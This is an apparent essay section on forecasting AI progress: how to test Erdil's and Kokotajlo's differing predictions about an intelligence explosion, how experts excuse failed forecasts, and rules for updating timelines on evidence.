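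Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil described the idea as a loop in which AI uses the same computing power ever more efficiently, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks research will probably speed up a lot once AI does all of it, which he considers slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

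| Result | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Value as an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50% | 10–20% | Separates them, but too late to be of much use if it happens |
| AI fully automates AI research in 2027 | Slightly over 50% | No figure, presumably much lower | Good, if an outsider can verify it |
| AI can beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027 | Follows from his forecast of superintelligence | Expects it | Poor, since both expect it |
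| AI-controlled robots fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027 | Probably follows too | Expects it | Poor, for the same reason |

Kokotajlo gives an explosion a 50 per cent chance and Erdil gives it 20 per cent, so an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to one and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6 to one. Erdil's two predictions are concrete, but AI succeeding at the tasks they describe would fit both views. Failure would probably count more against Kokotajlo's view, since it is hard to imagine a superintelligence that can't finish a video game.

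The two men could get a better test from the quantity that changed so many minds in November, which is how much AI speeds up a lab's progress. Ten years of progress in six months is a 20-fold acceleration. They could ask whether METR, or an evaluator with similar access, will estimate by the end of 2027 that AI has made some lab's progress at least five times as fast. That threshold is far enough above METR's present range that ordinary error is unlikely to decide the result, and it is well below what Kokotajlo's scenario would eventually produce. The labs would have to give the evaluators access again, and the two men would need to agree on how to count a refusal.

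### Defences of a failed prediction

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts. He asked some of them in advance how likely an event was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival's view was right. Their answers determined how much they should change their minds once the outcome was known. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts whose predictions failed usually changed their minds less than their answers implied they should. They gave much the same explanations whatever their politics, and several of these are easy to find or imagine in arguments about AI.

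A forecaster who predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would make over $100 billion in combined revenue in 2026 could claim to have been almost right, because the total would have passed that amount if OpenAI had counted partner sales in full. That is true, but a forecaster on the other side who had barely won would have been just as close to being wrong.

One defence of a missed forecast is that it was wrong only on timing. Todd found that the AI companies' leaders did quite well if "six months" was taken to mean six to 18 months, which is generous, since 18 months is three times as long. The defence is sound when the forecaster recorded a spread of dates at the start. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone grading them should use the medians they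 held when they published.

Forecasters can explain a missed forecast by saying that its conditions never held. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, which is reasonable and openly stated. But AI companies' leaders and staff are now calling for a slower pace. If 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the team and its critics could argue for years over whether some delay was "substantial". Defining the word with a number, such as a pause of at least three months at the leading lab, would prevent that.

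Someone who predicted disaster too early may call it "the right mistake" because predicting it too late would have been worse. Mowshowitz separates planning from forecasting. He says a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027, whatever probability one gives it. People can therefore plan cautiously without exaggerating their forecasts.

Wiblin published an explanation of why experts' timelines were getting longer just as those timelines began to shorten, and later called it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

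### Rules for changing one's mind

The most useful rule is to write down in advance how much each possible result would change the forecast, including unremarkable results. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20 per cent chance, and would move to 45 per cent if lab revenue passed $200 billion and to 5 per cent if it fell below $40 billion. If the forecaster gives those results chances of 10 and 5 per cent, revenue in between must lower the forecast to about 18 per cent, so that the three possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 20. Patel saw no reason to update on results inside the band, but those results are also weak evidence.

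Forecasters may soon be able to check such numbers against a neutral estimate from AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It lists as an open problem whether they can also judge how one event would change the chance of another.

Using several indicators also helps, provided they can fail independently. The AI Futures Project's three methods of estimating the date of automated coding all relied on one model of AI progress, and in November that model turned out to have missed the acceleration. An outside estimate of research speed would have been more useful than a fourth way of setting the same model's inputs.

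A review of past forecasts should include the misses as well as the hits. Todd scored the numbers in a March 2025 article and reported that they were too low, although critics had accused the article of hype. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also commits the grader by stating what evidence would reverse each verdict.

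Forecasters need to record unforeseen evidence separately. They shouldn't ignore METR's report just because nobody had named it in January, but if they can always appeal to something new, the named indicators can't settle disagreements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One was new measurements, including one of Claude Opus 4.6. Another was that Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the task length he thought automated coding required from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his forecast twice because of the same model. That may be justified, but readers can judge it only because the update lists the two reasons separately.

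A similar record of Patel's year might look like this:

| Evidence | Named as a trigger in January? | Result | Effect on Patel's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab revenue in 2026 | Yes | Inside the band | None stated |
| Continual learning | Yes | Not solved | None stated |
| Speed-up of research inside the labs | No, but Patel called it a crucial question | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast | Shorter |
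| AI's discoveries in mathematics | No | A Millennium Prize problem solved | Shorter |

For each unplanned entry, the forecaster should add the probability they would have given the result a year earlier, and what they would have concluded from the opposite result. Patel's timeline should not have shortened much after a spectacular year in mathematics if a stalled year would not have lengthened it. When the unplanned entries account for the whole change, as they did here, the forecaster should make them the named indicators for the following year.
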